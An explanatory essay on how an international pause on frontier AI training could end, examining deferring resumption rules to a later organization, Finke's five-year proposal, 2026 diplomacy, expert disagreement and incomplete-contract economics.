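# Leaving the resumption rules of an AI pause to a body created later

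## What it means to leave a pause's resumption rules for later

An international pause on AI development would be an agreement among states to stop building more capable AI systems, or to keep them below some limit. Most people who propose a pause want it to be temporary, because they expect large benefits from AI as well as large dangers and want development to resume once the dangers are under control. Governments that negotiate a pause therefore have to settle how it ends. They may be convinced that development should stop but not know what would make it safe to resume. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) observes that most writers on such agreements have concentrated on the restrictions. Some people see the lack of consensus about how a pause should end as a barrier to any agreement.

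Negotiators in this position could delay signing, and therefore the pause, until somebody works out the conditions for resuming. They could write down their best guess now. Or they could pause first and set up an organization afterwards to work out the conditions while the restrictions are in force. Pausing first puts the restrictions in place early, but each government has to accept them without knowing when or on what terms they will end.

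### A cap on training computation

The simplest pause to reason about is a cap on training computation. Developers train an AI model on many chips and can count the arithmetic operations this takes. Other things being equal, more operations give a more capable model. Suppose states agree that nobody may use more than C operations to train a single model. The word "pause" covers a cap like this as well as an outright halt, but the cap would not stop progress. Developers would still find better data and algorithms, so Finke expects AI to keep improving even if C is below what companies commonly use.

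States can loosen such a cap by changing one number, for example from C to 10C and later to 100C. Finke calls a condition for taking such a step a relaxation condition, and a condition for ending the agreement permanently a termination condition. The resumption rules of a pause are these conditions together with the procedure for deciding whether they have been met. The procedure is easy to overlook, but governments need one even when the condition is sensible. If two governments agreed to raise the cap to 10C "once developers can reliably control their models", they could disagree for years about whether that had happened unless they had named someone to decide.

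The default outcome is whether the cap stays or lapses if the parties fail to agree on resumption rules in time. It greatly affects each government's bargaining power. If a change needs everyone's agreement and the cap stays at C by default, a government that likes the pause can keep it in place by refusing every proposal. If the cap lapses by default, a government that wants to build can use the same tactic.

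States delegate when they authorize another body to propose, decide or apply rules. A state withdraws when it lawfully leaves an agreement, which formally remains in force for the others. If a leading AI power left, the rest might see little reason to stay. Finke assumes that the signatories have no technical means of halting one another's development, so a great power keeps to the cap mainly because violating it would damage its reputation. A government that dislikes the resumption rules could then leave or cheat with fairly minor consequences.

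### Four ways to write the ending

Negotiators could write criteria into the treaty, so that the cap goes to 10C when, say, a model of a stated capability has passed a stated test. Governments would then know what they were signing, and developers would know what to work towards. But a criterion clear enough to check tends to measure the danger only loosely, and people will exploit the gap. Companies with money at stake would try to satisfy the wording regardless of its purpose, and opponents of AI might try to keep the pause in place after the danger had passed. Finke, who raises both worries, also surveyed earlier arms control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Their drafters had mainly written rules for how single states could leave.

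A fixed end date avoids arguments over whether anyone has met the criteria. The cap expires on a set day unless a conference extends it, an arrangement with good precedent. But the date isn't tied to the level of danger. Developers who expect the cap to lapse can spend the last months preparing a burst of development, and interested parties know exactly when to lobby. Finke suggests that a date could serve as a stopgap while people work out something better.

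Some writers hold that humanity should never build AI above a certain level, and a treaty on that view would have no exit at all. It could still end. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how treaties operate, supplies rules where drafters wrote none. Finke picks out three of its articles:

- Under Article 54, the parties can end a treaty at any time if all of them consent.
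- Under Article 56, a state cannot withdraw from a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it.
- Under Article 62, a state can invoke a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do.

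For AI, a likely case under Article 62 would be a state outside the treaty gaining a realistic chance of overtaking the states inside it. Otherwise, the resumption rule in a treaty without an exit is unanimity, so one government that is content with the cap can keep it at C.

Under the remaining option, deferred exit, the restrictions apply at once and the parties leave the resumption rules for later. Finke arrives at this option by reversing the order of the early ozone regime. In 1985 governments worried about the ozone layer committed themselves to research and postponed binding limits. Because AI moves much faster, Finke would have governments impose the limits first and postpone the terms for lifting them. A period under the cap might also show how safety research fares under the restrictions. Finke grades the other options on how well they would track the real level of risk but leaves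 this one ungraded, which seems right because its grade would depend on rules that nobody has written.

Negotiators can combine these options. Finke recommends combining deferral with an expiry date, with a new organization proposing the rules during a five-year agreement. If the parties defer the rules without setting a deadline or an expiry date, and don't agree on an easier way to adopt the rules, the cap stays until every party consents to change it, just as it would under a treaty with no exit.

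### Proposing, adopting and certifying

What "leaving it to a later body" means depends on which powers the states hand over. If the body has the power to propose rules, it drafts resumption rules that the states can reject. If it has the power to adopt them, it can bind even states that dislike the result. If it has the power to certify, it declares when developers have met existing rules, and the cap then goes up.

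States can grant any of these powers and keep the others. Finke would let the new organization propose the rules and determine when developers have satisfied them, but leave the parties to adopt them. The power to adopt rules is presumably the last one a government protective of its independence would give up, because whoever holds it can commit that government to terms it has never seen.

How clearly adopting a rule can be separated from certifying that it has been met depends, however, on how precise the rule is. If the rule is that no tester can make a model produce harmful output in some fixed number of hours, certifying is mostly a matter of counting. If the rule instead requires an "established consensus" that methods for controlling superintelligent AI work, a condition Finke takes from an earlier treaty proposal, the certifier must decide who counts as an expert and how much dissent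 a consensus allows. Those decisions determine most of what the rule means. States that keep the power to adopt rules can therefore still hand much of it to the certifier through vague drafting.

### Why nobody can write the terms yet

Part of the difficulty is technical. Finke uses the word "preparedness" for everything that lowers the risk from AI, from safety research to a society's ability to withstand cyberattacks and economic upheaval, and says that how to tell when there is enough of it is an open problem. One possible test is whether developers can prove mathematically that a system meets its safety requirements, but many people in the field consider that intractable. Another is whether they can completely explain a model's outputs in terms of the concepts inside it, but researchers haven't agreed on how to turn that goal into a standard a model could pass or fail.

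Or they might test the system by having people attack it. Finke describes a trial in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful output from a protected model. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases, though many individual attempts worked. When the researchers opened the challenge to the public, several people beat all ten cases within five days. If a treaty had made the first trial its pass mark, the cap would have gone up based on a result that wider testing overturned in less than a week.

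A clean safety record under the cap would be even weaker evidence. It would show how systems trained with C operations behave in use, but the negotiators are asking about systems trained with 10C operations, which the cap has prevented anyone from building.

States would also have to agree on why they are pausing. A government that fears losing control of AI systems may be ready to raise the cap once researchers solve that problem, while one that fears mass unemployment or a shift in the military balance may see no reason to raise it. Public statements from the autumn of 2026 already emphasize different risks. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised AI-guided targeting, the integration of AI with nuclear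 command systems and the spread of falsehoods at the Security Council in November, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These lists overlap, but a body that drafted resumption rules from one would write different rules than if it had used the other.

Finke suspects that a survey of American and Chinese experts would now give contradictory answers and no clear majority, but thinks that beliefs will converge as the risks become more apparent. Anyone who favors deferral is counting on something like this. Convergence seems more likely on the technical problem, where research can produce a new test, than among governments that disagree because they stand to gain or lose different things. More evidence may not bring those governments together.

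### The situation in late 2026

In September 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies asked for a slower pace, which is less than a pause. Amodei wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, though progress would still seem fast. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed within days. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) lists the levels of international agreement in Amodei's plan, from the most feasible to the hardest: a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons, then testing before release, possibly through a global standards body, then a "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves. A speed limit needs no restart date, but somebody still has to decide what speed is safe, which takes much the same knowledge as writing resumption rules. The heads of Nvidia and Meta, however,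 want to press ahead at full speed, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

President Trump rejected the idea at once, writing on September 14 that the only guardrail the United States needs is a strong and smart president. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) reports an equally cool response from Beijing. According to *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026), Trump treats AI as a contest with China that America has to win, and Congress is too divided to act. At the UN General Assembly the following week, he refused any international scheme to govern AI. That same week, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, according to *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Aguirre, who heads the Future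 of Life Institute, a think tank, went further and called for a halt to the most dangerous capabilities, but he named no condition for lifting it.

In China, the September calls met with suspicion. When asked about Amodei's argument that a Chinese lead in AI would threaten US security, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper global governance. Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), an investigation by a Chinese state newspaper, quotes one analyst who says the front-runners want to "convert short-term tech leads into lasting institutional barriers". Another argues that testing and audits would burden newcomers more than established firms. The newspaper interviewed nobody who disagreed, and its analysts assert motives they cannot prove. In the US, David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, made a similar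 charge.

Part of the Chinese complaint is valid regardless of the executives' motives. A uniform cap on its own ought to help the country that is behind, because its developers can catch up to C while the leaders wait. Finke estimates that China is about seven months behind. But Amodei wants to combine a slower pace with continued controls on advanced chip exports to China, and without those chips Chinese developers might never reach C. The resumption rules would then determine when the leaders could move ahead again. Deferring those rules would mean asking Beijing to accept the freeze first and trust a body that does not yet exist to set them.

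Direct talks between the two governments have stayed well short of this. Before Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington in late September, an analyst told Forlini that their governments had no baseline agreement on which models to test or how. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. It did produce a channel for handling AI incidents and a plan for further talks in November, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Ahead of those talks, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When the leaders met again in Shenzhen, they agreed that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither side has explained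 how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Guterres has proposed the closest thing to a timetable. At a summit in Barbados on November 23, he urged UN member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). He suggested they start by agreeing on safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Whoever writes the resumption rules would need all three, and governments have yet to agree on them.

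As of early December 2026, no binding international pause exists. In Washington, the main result of the September debate was a one-page accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on September 29. Trump called it "morally binding", while *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only a start. In November he published principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit on self-improving AI, in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI now also wants to pace development.

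## Finke's five-year proposal for an organization that writes the rules

Finke proposes a five-year cap on the size of AI training runs, during which a new organization would draft the conditions for raising it. The parties would be the NATO states and China, which include the two leading AI powers, but Finke assumes that some state outside the agreement still has a realistic chance of developing frontier AI. The cap follows the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that would monitor training runs above 10²² operations and forbid any above 10²⁴. Because enforcement is weak, the plan has to stay tolerable to governments that could break it.

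A cap like this needs conditions for relaxing it because computation is only a proxy for danger. Finke thinks states could in principle restrict capabilities directly, for instance by banning systems that can copy themselves unaided or carry out cyberattacks at a stated level. Such a ban would target the danger itself, so it wouldn't need a condition for lifting it. But nobody has yet defined capability levels that developers couldn't game, and governments may disagree about which capabilities are too valuable to give up. Counting operations is easier, but it requires deciding later when to raise the permitted number.

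### Four desiderata and seven kinds of condition

Finke uses rough judgment to score the possible ways of ending a pause on four criteria. The first is accuracy, meaning that the cap should go up when development has become safe enough, and not before. The others are verifiability (whether the parties can tell that developers have met the condition), preservation of sovereignty (how much control each state keeps) and precedent (whether states have accepted something similar before).

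| Kind of condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A joint global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| No serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| No condition for relaxing the cap | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed end date | Low | High | Medium | High |
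| Rules left for later | Not scored | Not scored | High | Medium |

Arms control treaties usually let a single state leave by citing "extraordinary events." Under a condition based on incidents, the cap would rise after a period without serious harm from AI. Finke cites a count of 370 incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors, and warns that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose.

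The global project would pool frontier development in one monitored international effort while everyone else stayed under the cap. The project would still need rules for when to go further, but these would be easier to set because companies would no longer have to race one another. If the condition for ending the pause requires a particular state to take part, that state can prolong the pause by staying out.

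Finke ranks accuracy first but recommends the only option without an accuracy score. That option is a procedure for producing rules, so its accuracy depends partly on whether the parties adopt them. Let p be the chance that the parties adopt rules in time, a the accuracy of those rules, and b the accuracy of a fixed end date. Under Finke's plan the agreement expires if the parties adopt nothing, so its expected accuracy is pa + (1 − p)b. Finke scores b as low. Even if the organization's rules were as accurate as the best entry in the table, a 50% chance of adoption would put the plan's expected accuracy only midway between that of the rules and that of a fixed end date. The case for deferral therefore depends heavily on p, which depends more on governments than on AI research.

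Finke requires the organization's rules to address preparedness for rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic societal developments. This steers the organization towards conditions about preparedness, the only kind that scores high on accuracy. Finke sketches several such conditions, including a requirement that each government submit a report on its contingency plans, but doesn't recommend any of them and considers none sufficient by itself. AI companies could help by turning their existing rules for releasing models, which state what is necessary, into statements of what would be enough.

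The ozone regime, whose order Finke reverses, only partly supports the score for precedent. The Vienna Convention of 1985 led to binding limits two years later, in the Montreal Protocol, but no chemical company had to stop anything while it waited for them. AI developers would have to give up larger training runs from the first day. The ozone case is evidence that governments can write demanding rules after a vague start, but not that they will accept restraint before the terms for ending it are written.

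Finke's survey of treaties leaves out some closer cases. In 1982 the International Whaling Commission set commercial catch limits to zero, starting with the 1985/86 season. The clause, which the California Coastal Commission (2010) reproduces, also committed the whaling commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider other limits. It set a date for reviewing the ban but no test for lifting it, and the zero limits outlasted that date by decades. The bans on mining in Antarctica and on commercial fishing in the central Arctic Ocean also include terms for ending them. Including these cases would probably have raised deferral's score for precedent, but it would also have given readers more reason to worry about deferral.

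### The recommendation and Finke's reasons

The plan has six parts:

- The cap applies from the start, and the agreement ends after five years.
- The parties establish an organization that proposes relaxation conditions and later determines whether developers have met them.
- The conditions must cover the three kinds of preparedness above.
- The parties decide whether to accept the conditions.
- If they can't agree on conditions after five years, they may agree to extend the agreement by two years, or terminate it.
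- A party may withdraw because of extraordinary events, on four months' notice.

Finke wants an organization because experts don't yet agree on what adequate preparedness is, and notes that the organization might become unnecessary once they do. Finke leaves the final decision to the parties because some will worry about AI more than others, and conditions that all of them have to accept should be neither too lax nor too strict. Finke includes the withdrawal clause mainly because there may be a rival outside the agreement. Without such a rival, Finke would drop the clause, because the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did relatively well, whereas states made controversial use of exit clauses in other arms treaties.

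Finke is less definite about when the organization starts work. In the paper's abstract, the parties establish it at the beginning of the five years, but the conclusion specifies only that they do so at some point during that period. Negotiators would want to settle this, because if the parties took two years to agree on a budget, a director and a headquarters, the staff would have three years left for a problem that Finke considers unsolved.

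Finke doesn't explain in the summary of reasons why the term should be five years, but the literature on treaties supports a fixed term of some length. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, reports that more than half of a random sample of 234 international agreements were designed to be finite. She argues that a finite term suits cases where states are very unsure how the costs and benefits of cooperation will change, and her statistical tests support this. Governments can commit more firmly to an agreement they know they will get to renegotiate.

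Koremenos's main example is the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which set export quotas to hold up the price of coffee. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African producers were growing fast and wanted room to expand. According to Koremenos, they could not have negotiated a permanent division, but all of them could accept a temporary one. They changed the quotas in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% under the 1962 agreement to 30.8% under the 1983 one.

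China and the United States might accept a five-year cap for a similar reason, since neither would be freezing its relative position permanently. But if the talks fail, the lapse of an AI cap could be harder to undo than the lapse of a coffee agreement. Coffee exporters could set new quotas a year or two later. If a company trains a far more capable AI system after the cap lapses, other governments will know that such a system is possible whatever a new treaty says, and the treaty may not be able to contain the system either.

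### Years 0, 5 and 7

The cap takes effect in year 0, when no resumption rules exist. Over the next five years, the organization studies the problem, observes how safety research fares under the cap, and sends the parties a proposal. Any party can give notice of withdrawal during those years.

If the parties accept the proposal in year 5, the agreement enters a new phase in which the cap stays until the organization finds that developers have met the conditions. The recommendation gives no end date for this phase, so a government that accepts may be agreeing to a much longer pause than the one it originally signed, especially if the conditions prove harder to meet than expected.

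If the parties reject the proposal, they can agree to extend the deadline by two years. If they can't agree on that either, the agreement and its cap end. In year 7 they face the same choice, but the plan provides no further extension. They could negotiate a new treaty, but they would have to do it with no restrictions in force or only days left on the old ones.

The end of the agreement could be much more abrupt than a planned step from C to 10C. *AI data centers*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, reports that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued, it would reach about 380 times its present level after five years and about 4,000 times after seven. A cap on training would presumably slow construction, but companies would still want chips to run their existing models. The day after the agreement expired,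 they could use those chips for training, with algorithms that had improved for five or seven years.

### Where the four months come from

The notice period is about as long as a very fast builder needs to put up a large AI data center. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, says in *Our gigafactory of compute* that it built its Colossus site in 122 days after being told to expect 24 months, then doubled its size in another 92. Four months' warning would give the remaining parties at least some chance of building a comparable site before the departing state was free to exceed the cap. The period is also short enough that a signatory that saw an outsider catching up would not have to hold back for long.

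Four months is close to a record, however. Epoch AI assumes that a typical site needs 150 days just to go from a finished roof to first operation. Sites take 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. A departing state could also build first and give notice afterwards, because a limit on training runs doesn't forbid data centers. The warning helps least when a country is short of chips. A Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data center, by Epoch AI's estimate. If Washington gave notice, Beijing could hardly close that gap in four months.

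Research on other treaties suggests a longer notice period. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement*, a 2020 paper on environmental treaties, summarizes the usual argument that a long wait makes it harder for a state to leave suddenly to take advantage of the others. Helfer (2019), in *Taking Stock of Three Generations of Research on Treaty Exit*, cites a finding by Koremenos that treaties with enforcement problems are more likely than others to have long notice periods. Finke's agreement has a severe enforcement problem by assumption. But it would be hard to persuade a government to accept a two-year wait if it feared an outsider could overtake it in one. Negotiators might require long notice in general and allow four months only when there is evidence of such an outsider.

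They would also have to say who decides that an event is extraordinary. Under the text in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, each party decides this for itself and gives three months' notice. (Finke's appendix gives six months.) If an AI agreement used the same wording, a government that disliked the direction of the organization's draft could leave long before year 5. Its reputation would suffer, but its only firm legal commitment at any moment would be for the next four months.

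### A council of experts

Finke also considers leaving the judgment to a council of experts. Instead of writing a precise test in advance, governments would agree on the members, who would decide when preparedness was adequate. But governments could then fight over appointments instead of rules, since they may be able to guess how candidates will vote. And if experts disagree widely enough, the verdict will depend on who sits on the council even when every appointment is made in good faith.

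There is some recent evidence on how widely they disagree. To test whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, collected human judgments for comparison. They recruited ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience. An AI model wrote three proposals for each of 45 research questions, 135 in all. For each question, four of the researchers scored the three proposals from 1 to 5, working alone. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

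Baig and colleagues measured agreement by checking one researcher's preference between two proposals against the scores of the other pair of researchers, who had not been in the same discussion. Before any discussion, the preferences matched 53% of the time, when chance would give about 50%. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which was 49% afterwards across all levels of confidence. Agreement was 68% among judgments that researchers made with strong confidence after discussion, but these accounted for only 65 of the 353 comparisons.

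Agreement is higher on the final benchmark of 92 pairs, at an estimated 77%, because Baig and colleagues kept only confident judgments in which the researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. A more conventional measure gives 83% but, as Baig and colleagues point out, covers only 50 of the pairs. For a treaty, the lower figures are probably more relevant, because a council that has to rule on raising the cap can't drop the question when experts are unsure, as people building a benchmark can. Checking against the other pair also comes close to testing whether a different council would have reached the same verdict.

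Some of the disagreement would be easy to fix. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know of relevant earlier work. But 23% came from different expectations, for example about how well a technique would carry over to new situations or how future AI systems would behave. Another 21% came from different views of what makes research valuable. A council deciding whether 10C was safe would face these last two kinds of disagreement, and more reading time wouldn't necessarily resolve them.

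The experiment is small, and judging a research proposal differs from judging whether a system is safe. The researchers also worked fast, at 90 minutes for each batch of five questions, or about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the humans nor the models in *TASTE* had the resources to form a considered opinion. A treaty council would have months, a staff and its own test results, so it should do better than 53%. But all ten researchers worked in Britain or the United States and came from two organizations in the same field. Experts appointed by the American, Chinese and Turkish governments would presumably disagree more at the start. The parties couldn't hand the job to an AI model for now either, since the best one tested matched the human labels only 60% of the time.

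### Who has to agree in year 5

Under Finke's main plan, the organization's experts only propose and the states decide, so a split among the experts needn't determine the outcome. When the states sign, they have yet to settle their hardest bargain, over how much risk to accept and who gains from resuming. The organization can narrow their differences by testing methods and ruling out bad ideas, but it can't do much about a government that understands the proposal and would be better off without it.

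If every NATO member signs, there are 33 parties including China, and Finke's main version seems to give each of them a veto. Finke recognizes this problem and offers a variation in which the agreement needs only the consent of a designated subset to move into its next phase. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar rule for amendments, which need a majority that includes every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, according to the text UNODA publishes. For AI, the subset would almost have to include the United States and China. The variation removes the risk that a small state blocks the rules to win an unrelated concession. It doesn't resolve the disagreement between the two largest powers, and everyone else would have to accept in advance whatever those two can agree on.

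The expiry date then affects what the parties are likely to agree on. Because the cap lapses by default, a government that wants to build can refuse every draft and wait, while one that fears an unrestricted race has to offer concessions to keep any cap at all. Finke expects the need for consent to guard against rules that are too lax as well as too strict, but with expiry as the default, it guards much better against strict ones. A cautious government can veto a lax rule, but if the parties agree on nothing else, no restrictions remain. In this respect the parties would be back in the position of the ozone negotiators, where those who wanted limits had to win over those who didn't.

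Expiry is less of a problem if every major government is afraid of the race. They might disagree about how strict the rule should be, but all would prefer some rule to none, so a deadline would push them to settle. The convergence of beliefs that Finke expects would make this more likely. The two-year extension also helps in this case, if governments want an agreement but have run out of time. But it needs their consent too, so it can't bind a government that is waiting for the cap to lapse.

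## What contract theory says about leaving terms open

A pause without resumption rules is what economists call an incomplete contract, an agreement that does not say what to do in every situation. Nearly all real contracts have such gaps. Since the 1980s, economists have studied how these gaps affect the parties, focusing mostly on firms. Applying their results to treaties requires some care because great powers, unlike firms, generally can't take one another to court.

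### Residual control rights and hold-up

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, divide contractual rights into specific rights, which the contract lists, and residual rights, which cover everything else. Their simplest example is a publisher who hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies. If the publisher then learns that a second run would be profitable, and the contract doesn't provide for one, whoever owns the printing press decides whether to print it. Grossman and Hart define ownership as holding these residual rights of control. They add that a gap in a contract always comes with "some implicit or explicit default" that lets somebody choose.

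In a pause, who holds the residual rights depends on the default, meaning what happens to the cap if the parties fail to agree. If the cap lapses, each government regains the right to decide how large a model its companies may train. If the cap continues, every government with a veto has some control over training in all the other countries. Negotiators can leave the resumption rules open, but a default will apply even if they don't specify one, because the general law of treaties then requires unanimity.

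Grossman and Hart's model has two dates. At the first, two managers sign a contract and then each invests in the relationship, for instance by setting up a plant to suit the other firm. They can't write these investments into the contract because no court could check them. At the second date, the managers learn what the firms need to decide and bargain over it. Grossman and Hart assume that bargaining costs nothing and that both managers know the same facts, so they always reach an efficient deal. They split the gain from the deal equally.

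The damage occurs earlier, when the managers choose how much to invest. Let *d* be what one more unit of a manager's investment would add to that manager's benefit if there is a deal, and *n* what it would add if there isn't. The two firms together would do best if each manager invested until the cost of another unit reached *d*. But because the managers split the gain, each one stops when the cost reaches ½*d* + ½*n*, which gives half the weight to a no-deal outcome that never happens.

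If *n* is lower than *d*, the manager invests too little. Economists call this hold-up, where a party invests less because others can later bargain away part of its gain. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, illustrate it with a chef, a skipper and a tycoon on a luxury yacht. The chef can spend 100 learning a cuisine that would be worth 240 to the tycoon. If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef will later need both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. An equal three-way split gives the chef 80, which doesn't cover the cost, so the chef never learns the cuisine. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the skipper is replaceable, so the chef has to bargain only with the tycoon and gets 120, which covers the cost.

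### Safety research and verification under a pause

The same arithmetic applies to research on when it is safe to resume. Suppose a government could spend 100 developing a reliable test of whether developers can control a model trained with 10C operations, and the resulting agreement to raise the cap would be worth 240 to the parties in total. If two governments have to consent and they split the gain equally, the one that funds the research would get 120, so it goes ahead. If three have to consent, it would get only 80, so it doesn't fund the research. In Finke's main version, with 33 vetoes, it would get about 7. Real governments wouldn't divide the gain so evenly, since some have much more bargaining power than others, but each extra veto gives another government a chance to ask for a share.

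Verification may suffer more than research. Suppose China opens its data centers to foreign inspectors in the second year of a pause. It can't take back what the inspectors have learned. If Washington can still refuse to raise the cap, it can demand further concessions for its consent. A Chinese government that expects this will open fewer sites. Companies face a similar risk if they spend heavily to meet a likely standard and the organization then adopts a tougher one. Criteria in the original treaty would give them some protection. Finke's four desiderata don't include this drawback of deferral.

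What happens if the talks fail affects what governments invest in. If the cap stays in place without a deal, research on controlling much larger models has almost no use, because nobody is allowed to build them. In the formula, *n* is close to zero, so the incentive to do this research is about half what it should be. If the cap lapses instead, a government whose companies are about to train such models will want to be able to control them, so *n* is higher. But a lapse also makes chips and data centers more valuable if the talks fail, so governments may build too many of them in preparation. Hart and Moore note that overinvestment is possible in Grossman and Hart's model. An expiry date could therefore encourage both safety research and preparations for a race.

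Hart and Moore prove that, under their assumptions, people invest too little no matter who controls the assets. They also prove that no more than one person should have a veto over any asset, but this result assumes that people invest in their own skills, which they can withhold if bargaining fails. If that assumption held for a pause, the result would favor letting a single government decide when to resume. Hart and Moore give a counterexample in which two people build a physical asset together. If one of them owns it alone, the other has no reason to contribute, so joint ownership may be better.

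Published safety research and monitoring devices already installed in data centers are more like the physical asset, since a government can't easily withdraw them. If only Washington could decide when to resume, Beijing would have little reason to pay for either. This is a good reason to give vetoes to the two governments with the most to contribute, but not to a government with little to invest.

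### Could a treaty name an acceptable level of risk now?

*Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (Maskin and Tirole, 1999) questions the common explanation that contracts have gaps because people can't foresee or describe everything that might happen. Economists who gave this explanation also assumed that people could work out their expected payoffs, since otherwise they couldn't decide how much to invest. Maskin and Tirole argue that people who can work out their payoffs can write the contract in terms of them and fill in the physical details later. Under certain conditions, being unable to describe the future then leaves them no worse off.

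For a pause, this suggests that governments could name an acceptable level of risk now, without knowing which safety technique will succeed or what a good test looks like. They might agree to raise the cap to 10C once the added chance of a catastrophe falls below one in 100,000 per year, and let experts work out later how to estimate that chance. This is a serious objection to deferral, because not knowing the science is a reason to leave the test open but not to put off deciding how much risk to accept.

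A contract written in payoffs works only if the parties report their payoffs honestly. *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts* (Maskin, 2002) describes a procedure for getting honest reports. A buyer reports how much a good is worth, and the seller can challenge the report. If the seller does, the buyer pays a fine and must then choose between two offers.

Suppose the buyer reports a value of 50 when the true value is 80. The seller could challenge the report by offering a choice between no trade and one unit at a price of 60. A buyer who valued the good at 50 would lose 10 by buying and would choose no trade. The dishonest buyer gains 20 by buying, which reveals the lie. If the challenge fails, the seller pays a fine twice as large as the buyer's. The buyer therefore has a reason to tell the truth, and the seller has a reason to challenge only lies. A similar procedure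 makes the seller report costs honestly. Maskin then sets the price so that each side keeps the full gain from its own investment, which eliminates hold-up.

*Foundations of incomplete contracts* (Hart and Moore, 1999) responds to Maskin and Tirole with a model in which contracts really are incomplete. Maskin explains that Hart and Moore's result depends on the parties being unable to promise not to renegotiate. If there is also a vast number of possible situations, no contractual procedure leaves the parties better off than having no contract.

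Renegotiation can undermine the fine for a failed challenge. The fine has to go to an outsider, because a buyer who received it would have a reason to make even a justified challenge fail. But just before the seller pays it, both parties would prefer to split the money between themselves. A buyer who expects a large enough share again has a reason to make a justified challenge fail.

Maskin and Tirole think determined parties could find ways to rule out renegotiation. Maskin also offers a solution for parties who dislike risk. Instead of paying a fine to an outsider, a seller whose challenge fails enters a lottery with the buyer and is equally likely to pay or receive a large sum. The buyer gains nothing on average, but the seller wants to avoid the gamble. The lottery works in the model, but it's hard to imagine the United States and China settling a dispute over AI risk this way, and nobody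 could make the loser pay.

In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*, Hart and Moore (1988) argue that the parties' power to cancel a contract and negotiate a new one places "severe limitations" on the kinds of revision the original contract can build in. International law makes renegotiation even harder to rule out, since the parties to a treaty can end it at any time if they all consent.

Another problem is that no one can verify the risk. In Maskin's example, both traders know the true value and cost, but the court doesn't. With AI, the governments wouldn't know the chance of a catastrophe either, and two of them could honestly reach very different estimates from the same test results. Maskin's procedure exposes lies, but it can't settle an honest disagreement. Maskin also accepts that real people may not be able to forecast their payoffs as well as the theorem requires.

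So a risk level in the treaty wouldn't replace the later rulemaking, but negotiators should probably still try to agree on one. The organization would then know what its tests are meant to establish. Trying to agree would also show whether governments disagree about the facts, which research can help with, or about how much danger is worth accepting.

### Gaps left on purpose

Hart later turned to other explanations for incomplete contracts, a change that an article on the economics site VoxEU attributes to Maskin and Tirole's argument. *Hart on Incomplete Contracts* (Klein 2013) discusses work by Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart in which people leave gaps deliberately because an explicit clause can make later renegotiation harder. A provisional criterion in a pause treaty could have this effect. If the treaty promised 10C after three years without a serious incident, companies would come to feel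 entitled to the increase. A government that asked for a fourth year would seem to be breaking a promise, even if new evidence justified the delay.

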